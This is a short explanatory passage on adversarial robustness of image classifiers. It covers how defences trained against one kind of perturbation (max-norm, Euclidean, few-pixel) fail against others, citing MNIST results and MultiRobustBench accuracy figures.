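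Robustness to one kind of change often doesn't carry over to another. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, trained in the max norm, had 0% accuracy against attacks that change a few pixels by any amount. Of Schott and colleagues' alternatives, one had 80% accuracy under Euclidean attacks but 8% under max-norm attacks, and another had 77% under max-norm attacks but 39% under Euclidean attacks. Tramèr and colleagues cite three studies from 2019 in which robustness to norm-bounded noise came with less robustness to other small changes.

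The broadest test of this kind is MultiRobustBench, in which Dai and colleagues attacked 16 defended models with nine types of attack at 20 strengths. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, reports that accuracy against the worst of these attacks was below random guessing. Accuracy can fall that low because the adversary can choose an attack that causes a wrong answer, while random guesses are sometimes right. The strongest attacks may also damage the images, as on MNIST, so the figure does not measure how well the models resist milder attacks.
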